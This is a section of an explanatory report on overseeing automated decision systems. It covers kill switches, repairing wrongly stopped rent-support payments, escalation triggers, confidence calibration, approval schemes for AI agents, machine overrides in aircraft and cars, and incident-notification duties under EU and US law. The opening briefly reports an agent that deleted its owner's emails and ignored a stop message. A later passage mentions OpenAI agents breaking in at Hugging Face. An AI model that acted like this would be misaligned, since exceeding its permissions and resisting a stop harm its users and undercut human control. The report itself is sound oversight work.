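Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a kill switch with preset triggers works only if someone has foreseen the dangerous event, and that a rollback needs a safe state to return to. A person can press a stop button when something unforeseen goes wrong, but only after noticing it. Stopping an agent shouldn't depend on its cooperation. Withdrawing its access to files and accounts works even if the agent ignores a message to stop, as the one that deleted its owner's emails did.

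The interface should show users clearly when an action can't be undone. The design in *Task-State Governance* (2026) shows the user, before a rollback, which steps it will restore and which effects will remain. Such features are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Repairing past decisions

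Suppose an audit reveals the fault with four-weekly pay. The duty official pauses those cases and the developers correct the code, but neither step repays households for the support they have already lost.

The repair team searches the decision log for every reduction or stop since the fault began in which the tenant was paid every four weeks. It should first test this search on the wrong decisions that the audit found. If the search misses any of them, the description of the fault is too narrow. The full search gives about 1,500 cases a year. The team then runs the corrected software on the stored inputs for these cases, and about 360 results change.

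*Always-On Agents* recommends linking each of an agent's outside effects, such as a payment or a message, to the records that justified it. If a record turns out to be wrong, the deployer then has a limited list of effects to put right.

The agency should reopen all 360 cases itself. If it waited for appeals and one household in five appealed, it would reach only 72. Its lawyers should check before launch that officials may reopen a decision without an application and after the time limit for appeals, because changing the law could take longer than the repair. The team should restart payments as soon as the recalculation shows an error, and settle any remaining questions afterwards. It also needs a rule for households that were overpaid because of the same fault, because tenants will be afraid to answer the agency's letters if reopening a case can create a debt.

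At $2,400 per household, the back payments come to $864,000. But a household that borrowed $600 at the start of each month at 2 per cent monthly interest has paid $120 in interest by the end of the fourth month. If the landlord also charged $50 for each of the four late payments, the household is $320 worse off even after receiving its back payment. The agency could add a flat $320 without asking for receipts and let households with larger losses claim more, because requiring proof from everyone would make the people it had harmed do the work of documenting their losses.

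Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for financial and other damage, but only if the damage results from an infringement of that regulation. A household may have no claim under it if the agency handled the data lawfully but misapplied the rules on rent support. The agency should therefore have its own compensation policy and budget before launch.

Some of the harm will have spread beyond the payment. The agency may have told another office that a household no longer qualified, and that office may have withdrawn a discount. The team should send a correction to everyone who received the wrong result. It can also tell landlords that the arrears were the agency's fault, which may prevent an eviction. If 2 per cent of the 360 households have already lost their homes, about seven families need help finding somewhere to live. These families are the hardest to reach, since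 the agency's letters will go to their old addresses.

The agency should count a case as repaired only when the household has received the money, which it can verify by checking closed cases at random. If payments to 40 of the 360 households fail because their bank details have changed, the team still has to find and pay those 40.

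## When the system passes a case to a person or overrules one

The rent-support system escalates 10,000 of its 200,000 cases a year, meaning it passes them to an official. The escalation rule determines which households get a person's attention, and the agency may have adopted it just by leaving the supplier's default setting in place. The assessment should state the rule, give the reason for it and show that the agency has enough officials to handle the escalated cases.

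### Five reasons to refer a case

An organisation can set a system to refer a case when:

- the system has low confidence in its result
- the stakes are high, for example because a household would lose its whole payment
- the action is irreversible, such as deleting a file that has no backup
- the input is unfamiliar, such as a kind of income that hardly appears in the training data
- the affected person asks for a referral

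Each trigger misses some cases, so most systems need several. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives the example of software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials. It handles most reports alone, but refers a report to a person if it can't interpret it or if there is doubt about how serious the effect was or whether the drug caused it. The software has to detect that doubt itself, so if it classifies a serious reaction as non-serious, no person sees the report.

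Triggers for high-stakes and irreversible actions don't depend on the software's confidence if the organisation writes them as fixed rules. For example, the payment system can hold every reduction of more than $500 a month until an official confirms it. But that rule doesn't protect a household that loses $450 a month.

The last trigger works only if people know that a system is deciding about them. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can classify a chest X-ray without a radiologist looking at it. Patients don't learn that software read the image, and they have no formal way to ask a clinician to check it. If the software misses the disease, the patient goes home untreated and may infect others.

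Clinics use this software because they have too few radiologists, so a right to ask for a radiologist might only put patients on a long waiting list. A clinic could offer a laboratory test instead. An organisation that adds any trigger for referring cases has to say who or what will handle them.

### Checking the system's confidence

Low confidence is an easy trigger for passing a case to a person, because most models already produce a confidence score. But the score may only measure how closely a case resembles earlier ones, not the chance that the result is right. It also can't reflect errors in the data. If the tax record belongs to another person with the same name, nothing in the file will show the mistake. A language model that writes "I am 95 per cent sure" may have been trained to sound confident because people prefer confident answers.

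Officials audited 1,500 reductions and stops and found that 45 were wrong. The agency can check the scores against these cases by sorting them by score, dividing them into thirds and comparing the number of errors that the scores predict in each third with the number that officials found.

| Cases, by score | Average confidence | Errors the scores predict | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 500 | 99.5% | 2 or 3 | 20 |
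| Middle 500 | 97% | 15 | 9 |
| Lowest 500 | 92% | 40 | 16 |

On average, the system's confidence scores look slightly too low, since their mean is 96.2 per cent and 97 per cent of its results were right. But in the third of results with the highest scores, the system made eight times as many errors as those scores imply. Chance doesn't explain the difference, because the 95 per cent interval for that group's error rate runs from 2.6 to 6.1 per cent, while the scores imply a rate of 0.5 per cent.

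Suppose 15 of those 20 errors involve tenants paid every four weeks. Double-counting wages makes these tenants' incomes appear far above the limit, so their cases look clear, and the software's confidence rises with the size of the error.

The agency can correct the scores by replacing 99.5 per cent with 96 per cent for every case in the top third. The new score is accurate, but it is the same for all 500 cases, so it doesn't help anyone find the 20 errors. The agency needs a separate trigger to find those, such as "paid every four weeks". It also has to repeat the check after each software update.

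Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the agent can recognize its own uncertainty to some extent, though Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. To find out how often the agent fails to ask when it should, a deployer needs to review the runs in which it did not stop.

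### How many cases to refer

Suppose a proper review takes 25 minutes, made up of 20 to examine the file and five to record the reasons, and officials handle referrals on 220 days a year. The 10,000 referrals then take:

10,000 × 25 ÷ 60 ÷ 220 = 18.9 hours a day

If each official has six hours a day for this work, the agency needs four officials (3.2, rounded up). If referrals triple to 30,000, the work takes 56.8 hours a day and the agency needs ten.

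The agency could triple the referrals and keep the same four officials, who would then have about ten and a half minutes per case. Suppose it adds the 20,000 lowest-scoring reductions and stops, which according to the audit contain about 500 of the year's 900 errors. Suppose also that the system proposes a wrong result in 1,000 of the original 10,000 referrals, and that officials correct 40 per cent of wrong proposals when they have 25 minutes per case but only 20 per cent when they have ten and a half.

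| | Errors in automatic reductions and stops | Errors left in referred cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 referrals, four officials | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |
| 30,000 referrals, four officials | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| 30,000 referrals, ten officials | 400 | 900 | 1,300 |

With four officials, the system's errors fall by more than half, but total errors still rise because the officials now rush the difficult cases they used to examine properly. An agency that measures only the automatic decisions would miss this increase and report a large improvement.

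With ten officials, the total falls by 200, but this takes about 8,300 extra hours, or 42 hours for each error corrected. Referring all 1,500 reductions and stops that affect tenants paid every four weeks would take much less time. About 360 of these are wrong. Officials would correct 144 of them in 625 hours, or about four hours each, and the four officials already have that much time to spare. This is a sensible stopgap until the developers fix the fault. These figures leave out correct results that officials wrongly change. Counting them would make the larger scheme look even worse.

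The daily average also doesn't account for busy days. Four officials can review 57 cases a day, and about 45 arrive on average. If one official is ill, the other three can review only 43, so the queue grows slowly. If 100 cases arrive on the first of the month, it grows at once. Some teams will want the software to refer fewer cases when the queue is long. The agency shouldn't allow this, because whether a person reviewed a household's case would then depend on the date.

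### When nobody answers

Every referral needs a default outcome in case no person responds in time. There are four main options, and the right one depends on who the delay would harm.

An agent should wait for a person's approval before deleting a file that has no backup, even if that takes weeks. A full drive is inconvenient in the meantime, but nobody loses any work.

A payment system that asks a customer to confirm a large transfer to a new account should refuse the transfer if the customer doesn't confirm it in time. Leaving the request open would give a thief longer to trick the customer into confirming it. A customer who wanted to make the transfer can start again.

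The rent-support agency should continue the existing payment while a case is in the queue, because a tenant can't postpone the rent. Some households will then receive money they weren't entitled to. If a $600 monthly payment continues three months too long, the household could owe $1,800 because the agency was slow. The agency should therefore decide in advance not to reclaim money paid during its own delay.

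A car on a motorway can't wait or refuse, and continuing may be dangerous if a sensor has failed. It has to take the safest action still available, usually a controlled stop.

The assessment should also set a time limit for a person to respond and require a monthly count of cases that ended by default because nobody did, since these are autonomous decisions too. A default that suits the organisation is a particular risk, because a benefits office, for example, has little reason to hire more staff if it saves money whenever nobody answers.

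### Approving what an agent does

People can supervise an agent by approving each step, approving at set points or reviewing its work afterwards. The table compares how much work each method requires of them when an agent takes 4,000 actions in a week. The second row assumes that 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, the share that Anthropic estimated from nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents.

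| Scheme | A person's work per week | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each step | 4,000 requests at 30 seconds: 33 hours | Short tasks with dangerous steps | The person stops reading |
| Approve irreversible actions | 32 requests at three minutes: 1.6 hours | Long tasks with few such actions | Small changes add up between requests |
| Review a sample afterwards | 100 actions at two minutes: 3.3 hours | Actions that someone can still undo | The review may come too late |

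Anthropic's figures from late 2025 and early 2026 suggest that users choose to stop approving each action as they gain experience. Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

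Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still watch the agent and step in when it matters. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one, whereas someone who has turned approval off has to interrupt. Not every interruption is a correction. In 32 per cent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something, while in 17 per cent they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also don't show how often users should have interrupted and didn't.

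Some human involvement was apparent in 87 per cent of tool uses on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic's own model made these classifications, and the company couldn't see what its customers checked later.

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites a 93 per cent approval rate for agents' permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. The developer Simon Willison prefers Anthropic's "auto mode", in which software screens the actions instead, but notes that it would not have prevented the action in 11 per cent of cases.

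Requiring human approval at set points is the best method to start with for most long tasks. Singapore's guidance on agents recommends it for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any limits the user has set. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asked for the user's approval before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

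The deployer must also address harm that builds up between approvals. An agent might change 200 customer records, each change harmless and reversible on its own, and leave nobody able to tell which records are right. A limit on the number of changes per run stops the agent before that happens. Later reviews also need a schedule. If backups last 30 days, a monthly review could come just after the last good copy has expired, so the reviewer should check weekly.

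A deployer can require fewer human approvals as an agent proves reliable, but the evidence should come from the same kind of action. For example, a thousand correct file moves don't show that the agent can be trusted to send money.

### When the machine overrules the pilot

In a machine override, the system blocks, replaces or counters what a person has decided or done. The deadliest known example involved MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX that used no machine learning and could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed the following March, bringing the total deaths to 346.

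Indonesia's accident investigators found that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down (Los Angeles Times, 2019). The investigators also blamed inadequate training and poor maintenance.

The pilots had a procedure for overriding MCAS. But according to Newser, Boeing hadn't described the function in the flight manual or in crew training, so the crew had to work out what was happening while the aircraft was diving. Boeing had followed guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the assumptions about the crew's response,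 coupled with the repeated MCAS activations, were "incorrect".

The US accident investigator, the NTSB, examined those assumptions for both crashes, and its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) made seven recommendations to the FAA. The crews had faced several alarms at once, which added to their workload, and they did not immediately carry out the right procedure. Aerospace America reports that the NTSB wanted tests to cover every alert pilots might see during such a failure, and that Boeing hadn't done this the first time.

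An assessor should therefore test any claim that the operator will intervene. The test should use typical operators rather than test pilots. They shouldn't know which failure is coming, and the other alarms should sound too. Even then, a small test proves little. If all 20 pilots in a test respond in time, the true share who would respond too late could still be as high as 14 per cent.

### Ten seconds to take over a car

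Unlike MCAS, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) assumes that the person may not respond. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The driver may stop watching the road but must remain available to take over.

When the system reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand", a request that the driver take control. The handover works as follows:

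1. The system warns the driver with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It switches off any film or other entertainment on the car's own screens, and keeps driving.
2. After four seconds at the latest, the warning becomes more urgent and includes vibration or another physical signal, unless the car is standing still.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system begins to stop the car, no earlier than ten seconds after the first warning. It turns on the hazard lights and normally brakes no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

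At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs about 160 more to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². The system must therefore be able to drive safely for more than half a kilometre after asking the driver to take over. If the problem is known beforehand, such as the end of the motorway, the system must ask early enough to stop before getting there. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop at once.

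The system may start to stop the car after ten seconds at the earliest, but this minimum does not show that every driver can take over safely in that time. The Regulation also requires the system to look for at least two signs within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or head movements. The system must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second. Before handing over to a driver who has only taken hold of the wheel, it must confirm that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze.

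Driver-assistance systems don't offer this protection, because the driver is responsible throughout and has to notice the problem alone. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the automation specialist at ETSC, a European road-safety group, calls it "a recipe for disaster" to have drivers monitor a machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second.

Regulation 157 also allows the car to overrule the driver. According to its introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time", but paragraph 6.3.6 makes an exception. If the system detects that the driver's steering, braking or accelerating is about to cause a collision, it may reduce or suppress that input. It may also delay switching off until an emergency manoeuvre has removed the danger.

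This exception is defensible because a driver who wakes suddenly and steers towards a lorry has no time to reconsider, and the suppression lasts only as long as the danger. But the system could be wrong about the lorry. The car must log the date, time and software version for every suppression. The minimum record doesn't include how hard or in which direction the driver steered, so an investigator may need another recorder to find out whether the driver was right.

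A fully driverless car may have no one to hand over to. In June 2026 a UN forum approved global rules for such vehicles. The draft UN Regulation among them can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because a notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

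### What to record about a machine override

For each way a system can overrule a person, the assessment should record when the system prevails, what evidence it relies on, how the person regains control and whether that person has practised this. An assessment of the rent-support software needs the same entries as one of an aircraft or a car, as this table shows.

| | MCAS on the 737 MAX | Car under Regulation 157 | Rent-support software |
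|---|---|---|---|
| When does it prevail? | When one sensor showed the nose too high | When the driver's input is about to cause a collision | When the nightly run disagrees with an official's correction |
| Can the person regain control? | Yes, by a procedure the crew had to identify under pressure | Yes, once the danger has passed | Only if the official can lock the case |
| Has the person practised? | No, crew training left MCAS out | Depends on national rules and the manufacturer | The agency has to arrange it |

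The last column describes a fault that is easy to build by accident. Suppose an official restores a tenant's payment on Tuesday. That night the software reads the same faulty tax record and stops the payment again. The official restores it again on Wednesday, and the software stops it again. A test of the override button would not reveal the fault, because each correction works when the official makes it. The official needs a lock that stops the software from acting on the case until the next renewal or until someone has corrected the tax record.

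Sometimes the software should overrule a person, at least briefly. If an official types $6,000 instead of $600, the payment system can hold the payment until a second official confirms the amount. The hold delays the payment by a few minutes, and a person can lift it. If the second official has gone home, the household should get its usual $600 that night and any difference later.

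## Who must be told, when and of what

Laws on automated decisions require notices before an organisation starts to use a system, when the system decides something about a person, and after something goes wrong. An agency can send all these notices on time and still never tell an official that the software reversed a correction she made.

### Before use

| Rule | Who receives the notice | Content | Deadline | Applies from |
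|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Level II and above | Clients, through every channel the service uses | Software will make all or part of the decision | Before the decision | April 2020, for new systems |
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | People whose data the organisation uses | The existence of solely automated decisions, their logic and likely consequences | When it collects the data, or within a month if the data come from elsewhere | 25 May 2018 |
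| California, pre-use notice | Consumers | Why and how the business uses the technology, and the rights to opt out and get information | At or before data collection | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Consumers | They are dealing with an automated system | At the point of interaction | 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(7) | Workers and their representatives | The employer will use a high-risk system on them | Before use at the workplace | 2 December 2027 |
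| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | People about whom a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions | They are subject to the system | None stated | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 27(3) | Market surveillance authority | The results of the impact assessment | After the assessment, with no number of days | 2 December 2027 |

In Canada, the notice required depends on the impact level. Before the 2025 amendments to the directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required no notice at Level I. At Levels III and IV, a department also had to publish a plain-language description of the system on its website. With the sixtieth mitigation point, the rent-support agency moves from Level III to Level II, so it would not have to publish that description either.

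A consumer who reads California's notice can usually opt out or appeal to a person. A tenant who depends on rent support can't take the case to another agency, so advance notice mainly helps the groups that represent tenants. They can ask how the system treats unusual incomes before it stops anyone's payment.

Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act doesn't list what the notice should contain. However, the page *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces Recital 93, which recommends that deployers describe the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and mention the right to an explanation. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own.

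Under Article 27(3), the deployer sends the authority the completed template. If the facts later change, Article 27(2) requires the deployer to update its information, but doesn't expressly require it to send the update to the authority. Suppose the rent-support agency reports that officials will decide 10,000 cases a year, then changes a setting so that they decide only 4,000. The authority's file could still show the old figure years later, so the agency should send the correction anyway.

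### At the decision

| Rule | What the person can get | When | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | An explanation of a refusal and the ways to challenge it | With the decision, except at the lowest end of the scale | April 2020, with later amendments |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Information about the logic; human intervention and a chance to contest | On request, normally within a month | 25 May 2018 |
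| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Information about the decision; a chance to comment, reach a person and contest | No number of days in the article | 5 February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, with no deadline | 2 December 2027 in practice |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | A description of the system's role; correction of data; human review | Description within 30 days of an adverse outcome | 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it |

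For a benefits agency that relies on a statute, the rights to human intervention and to contest have to come from that statute.

Article 86 covers some decisions that Article 22 leaves out. It applies when a deployer decides "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if an official studied the file first. But the person must ask, and must believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

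The deadlines matter because rent is due every month. Under the Colorado law, a tenant whose support stops on the first might learn what part the software played only on the thirty-first. The Colorado General Assembly has left the details of this notice to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law covers only decisions made on or after its start date. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 must first give the company 60 days to correct a violation, where correction is possible. A company that sends no notices may therefore escape a penalty by starting to send them after a warning.

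A prompt notice is of little use if the tenant can't check it. Suppose a tenant earns $1,500 every four weeks and the monthly income limit is $2,400. Two wages arrive in March, and the software stops the payment. The tenant can see the mistake if the letter lists two wages of $1,500, on 2 and 30 March, but not if the only reason given is that the household's income is above the limit.

It is uncertain whether the law requires the more detailed letter. The EU's Court of Justice moved towards requiring that detail in February 2025 (case C-203/22), in a case where a company had refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data, and that a formula alone was not enough. But this right, too, applies only on request. The agency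 should put the figures in the first letter, which costs almost nothing and will prevent some appeals.

### After a fault

| Duty | Who informs whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5): the system presents a risk | Deployer informs the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspends use | Without undue delay | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5): serious incident | Deployer informs the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately | 2 December 2027 |
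| EU AI Act, Article 73: serious incident | Provider reports to the authority where it happened | 15 days at most | 2 December 2027 in practice |
| The same, if someone has died | As above | 10 days at most | As above |
| The same, if it irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement | As above | 2 days at most | As above |
| US crash reporting for automated driving | Company named in the order reports to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA | 5 days for specified crashes, monthly for other reportable ones | June 2025 in its present form |

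Articles 73 and 86 have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But both apply only to high-risk systems, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. For a rent-support system, both articles therefore start in practice on the same dates as Article 27.

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For benefit systems, an infringement of fundamental rights is the most likely reason to report and the least clear. The literal wording could cover a single unlawful decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets it narrowly, so that a provider reports only infringements that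 significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region.

The European Commission argues that without this limit, authorities would receive many reports that need no action. That concern is fair, but the draft gives no number for "large scale". A fault that affects 120 households in one city may look small to the provider and the authority, even if thirty other cities have the same fault.

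The time limits start when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, so it can't routinely wait the full 15 days. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

The law firm Freshfields notes that, under the draft guidance, the deployer's duty to inform "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer in that time, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The guidance was still not final in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), although the Act set a deadline of August 2025. At that point only a few member states had notified the Commission of their contact points. A deployer should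 therefore find out before launch which office takes its reports.

If one company has built both a general-purpose AI model and the high-risk system that runs on it, it usually reports to the European Commission's AI Office instead. The AI Office then passes the information to the authority in the company's home country, which may not be where the tenants live.

Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. OpenAI told the office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

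The authority has seven days after receiving a report under Article 73 to take appropriate measures. It must notify the Commission and, in fundamental-rights cases, the public bodies that protect those rights. The article does not require anyone to inform the people who were harmed. The GDPR requires data controllers to inform people of personal data breaches that put them at high risk, but a wrong decision is not usually a data breach, because no security has failed.

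The US crash rules use simpler triggers. NHTSA requires companies, but not individual car owners, to report a crash within five days of receiving notice of it if the crash kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag, or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A company can check most of these on the day of the crash without a legal opinion, whereas deciding what counts as "large scale" may take weeks of argument.

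### Does anyone have to report the override itself?

A planned use, a decision or an incident triggers most of these duties. The table shows how they apply to four events that can happen inside the rent-support agency.

| Event | Who would benefit from knowing | Duty to inform them |
|---|---|---|
| An official changes the system's result | Other officials, the provider | None |
| The nightly run reverses an official's correction | That official | None |
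| The system passes a case to an official | The tenant | None |
| Nobody answers and the default applies | The tenant, the official's manager | None |

Canada comes closest for the first event. The 2024 draft of its amended directive requires departments to document human overrides, but people will see those records only if they look for them.

A tenant who asks about the system's role under Article 86 may learn indirectly of an override, for example that the software proposed a renewal and an official stopped the payment. But the agency could reply that an official who rejected the output didn't base the decision on it, in which case the tenant has no right to that explanation. Colorado's description has a similar limit, because the law covers only technology that materially influences a decision. A tenant might therefore learn more when an official follows the system than when an official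 overrules it.

The American crash order covers some handovers because it includes crashes in which the automated system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. For example, the company has to report a crash if its car hands control to the driver and hits a cyclist ten seconds later. It doesn't have to report a handover if the driver brakes in time, even if similar near misses keep happening.

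None of these rules requires a notice just because a person or a machine overrode the other, or because a system escalated a case. Vehicle rules do require such notices. A self-driving car must issue a transition demand to alert the driver when it needs help, and aviation rules require a notice when a machine's instruction conflicts with a person's.

### What pilots must tell air traffic control

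Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft. If it calculates that two aircraft may collide, it instructs the crew to climb or descend, and the crew must normally obey even if a controller has told them to do the opposite.

Under the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, this is what follows:

1. The crew flies the manoeuvre.
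2. As soon as their workload permits, they tell the controller that they are following a collision-avoidance instruction, using a short standard phrase.
3. The controller acknowledges and stops trying to change that aircraft's flight path. The controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft that the manoeuvre affects.
4. Once the danger has passed, the crew reports that they are clear of the conflict and returning to their clearance.

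The crew has to report an instruction from the system only if it makes them depart from their clearance. If they were already climbing as the controller had asked, and the system tells them to keep climbing, the controller still knows what the aircraft is doing and the crew doesn't need to report the instruction. US regulations also require a pilot who deviates from a clearance for this reason to notify air traffic control as soon as possible.

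The collision over Überlingen in Germany on 1 July 2002 shows what can happen without that information. A controller instructed a Tupolev to descend while its collision-avoidance system was issuing an instruction to climb. The crew of the other aircraft, a Boeing 757, were following their own system's instruction to descend. The controller didn't know about either system's instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. The Boeing's crew reported their descent only seconds before the collision, and the message had no effect. Because a report can arrive too late for the controller to act, aviation relies first on the rule that crews follow the collision-avoidance system, and only then on their report.

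### When an override notice is worth sending

Aviation suggests that such a notice helps when someone else is acting on the old decision and can still adjust. An official is in that position when the nightly run reverses her correction. She has told the tenant that the money is coming and may have closed the file. An automatic message the next morning would let her lock the case before the rent is due. These reversals should be rare, and the agency would probably want to investigate every one.

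Notices also help reveal patterns. Suppose six officials each correct two cases in a week because the software counted a wage twice. Two odd cases look like bad luck to each official. A weekly list of overrides, sorted by reason, would show twelve cases with the same cause, and the provider could check whether other customers have the same problem.

The most common objection is alarm fatigue. In the earlier example, officials changed 420 of the 10,000 results the system proposed to them. Over 220 working days, that is about two a day, few enough for a senior official to read. If the agency also sent a message for every escalation, the official would get about 45 more a day and would struggle to find the two that matter. Most escalations are routine, so a monthly count is enough for managers.

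People may also change their behaviour to keep the number of reported overrides down. Some local managers in Poland's employment service discouraged overrides because they feared scrutiny, and a notice to head office about each one would have made that worse. California's 2014 rules required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often the software failed or the test driver took over for safety reasons. A company could lower its count by testing on easy roads or having drivers wait longer to intervene. An agency can reduce this problem by using override notices to look for faults in the software and keeping them out of staff appraisals and office rankings.

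Deciding how much to disclose is harder for fraud controls. If the system passes a case to an official because a tenant's bank account appears in nine other claims, a detailed notice would teach a fraudster to use a different account for each claim. California lets businesses omit information from the pre-use notice if it would weaken their defences against fraud, and money-laundering laws forbid banks to tell a customer that they have reported a suspicion.

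An agency can disclose that a case has been escalated without disclosing what triggered the escalation. It can tell every tenant whose case is waiting that an official will decide it, by what date, and that the payment continues until then. This gives tenants the information that matters for the rent but little that would help a dishonest one. If the agency uses the same wording for all escalations, tenants can't tell from the letter whether fraud is suspected.

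The rent-support agency should send an individual notice when the software reverses an official's correction, when a tenant's case starts waiting, and when a case is decided by default because nobody answered. It can report ordinary human overrides in a weekly list.

### A notification plan for 120 stopped payments

Suppose an audit finds on day 0 that a software update has wrongly stopped monthly payments of $600 to each of 120 households, a total of $72,000 a month. The agency is in an EU country, bought the system from an outside provider and first used it after 2 December 2027, so the AI Act's high-risk rules apply in full.

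| When | Who informs whom | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, within an hour | Auditor informs the duty official and the senior official responsible | The fault, the version number, the need to pause further stops | Good practice |
| Day 0 | Agency informs the provider | Version, number of cases, examples without names | Legal duty if the system presents a risk or this is a serious incident; otherwise good practice |
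| Day 0 or 1 | Agency informs the market surveillance authority | The same facts, and that it has suspended the affected use | As above |
| Day 1 | Agency calls and writes to the 120 households | The mistake, the date of the payment, a contact | Good practice; national law usually requires a letter with the corrected decision |
| Day 1 | Agency informs its call centre and caseworkers | How to recognise an affected household and what to promise | Good practice |
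| By day 3 | Agency informs the data protection authority | The breach, its likely consequences and the response | Legal duty only if there was a personal data breach that may put people at risk |
| By day 7 | Agency informs other offices that received the wrong data | The corrected data | Legal duty under Article 19 of the GDPR where it has corrected personal data; the seven-day limit is good practice |
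| By day 15 | Provider reports to the authority | Cause, harm, risk assessment and corrective action | Legal duty if this is a serious incident |
| Day 30 | Agency informs the public and tenants' groups | Number of households, cause, how many have their money | Good practice |

The agency probably has to inform the provider and the authority even if the fault isn't a serious incident. Article 26(5) applies as soon as a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An update that stops rent payments for households that qualify arguably meets that test, because a family that loses the money can lose its home. The agency would then also have to suspend use of the system.

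To decide whether a serious incident has occurred, the agency needs to know who the 120 are. If they are a random mix, 120 households in one city probably fall short of the Commission's "large scale". If all of them have foreign-sounding names, the case looks much more like the draft's credit-scoring example. The agency should also ask whether anyone has become seriously ill because of the lost payment, since one such case can be enough under the health heading. The two days after the audit are a good time to call every household, because one call can cover both the payment and these questions.

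If it is still unclear after a week whether the threshold has been met, the provider should send an incomplete first report. That takes a few hours of work, while a missed deadline could bring a fine. The agency should write down why it thinks the threshold has or hasn't been met.

An agency should contact the provider on day 0, before its own investigation is complete, because the provider may know of failures elsewhere that the agency can't see and that shorten the reporting deadline. If the same update has stopped payments in three EU countries, a serious incident may also be a widespread infringement, which the provider has to report within two days instead of 15. The provider also has to inform its other customers when it corrects a system that doesn't comply with the Act.

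Removing the faulty update at once can conflict with Article 73. After a serious incident, the provider may not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. The draft guidance lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as possible alterations. The agency should therefore suspend the payment stops, keep a copy of the software and the logs, and let the provider notify the authority before anyone restores the old version. Meanwhile, officials can restart the households' 120 payments by hand. At 20 minutes each, this takes about 40 hours of work, which eight officials can finish in a day.

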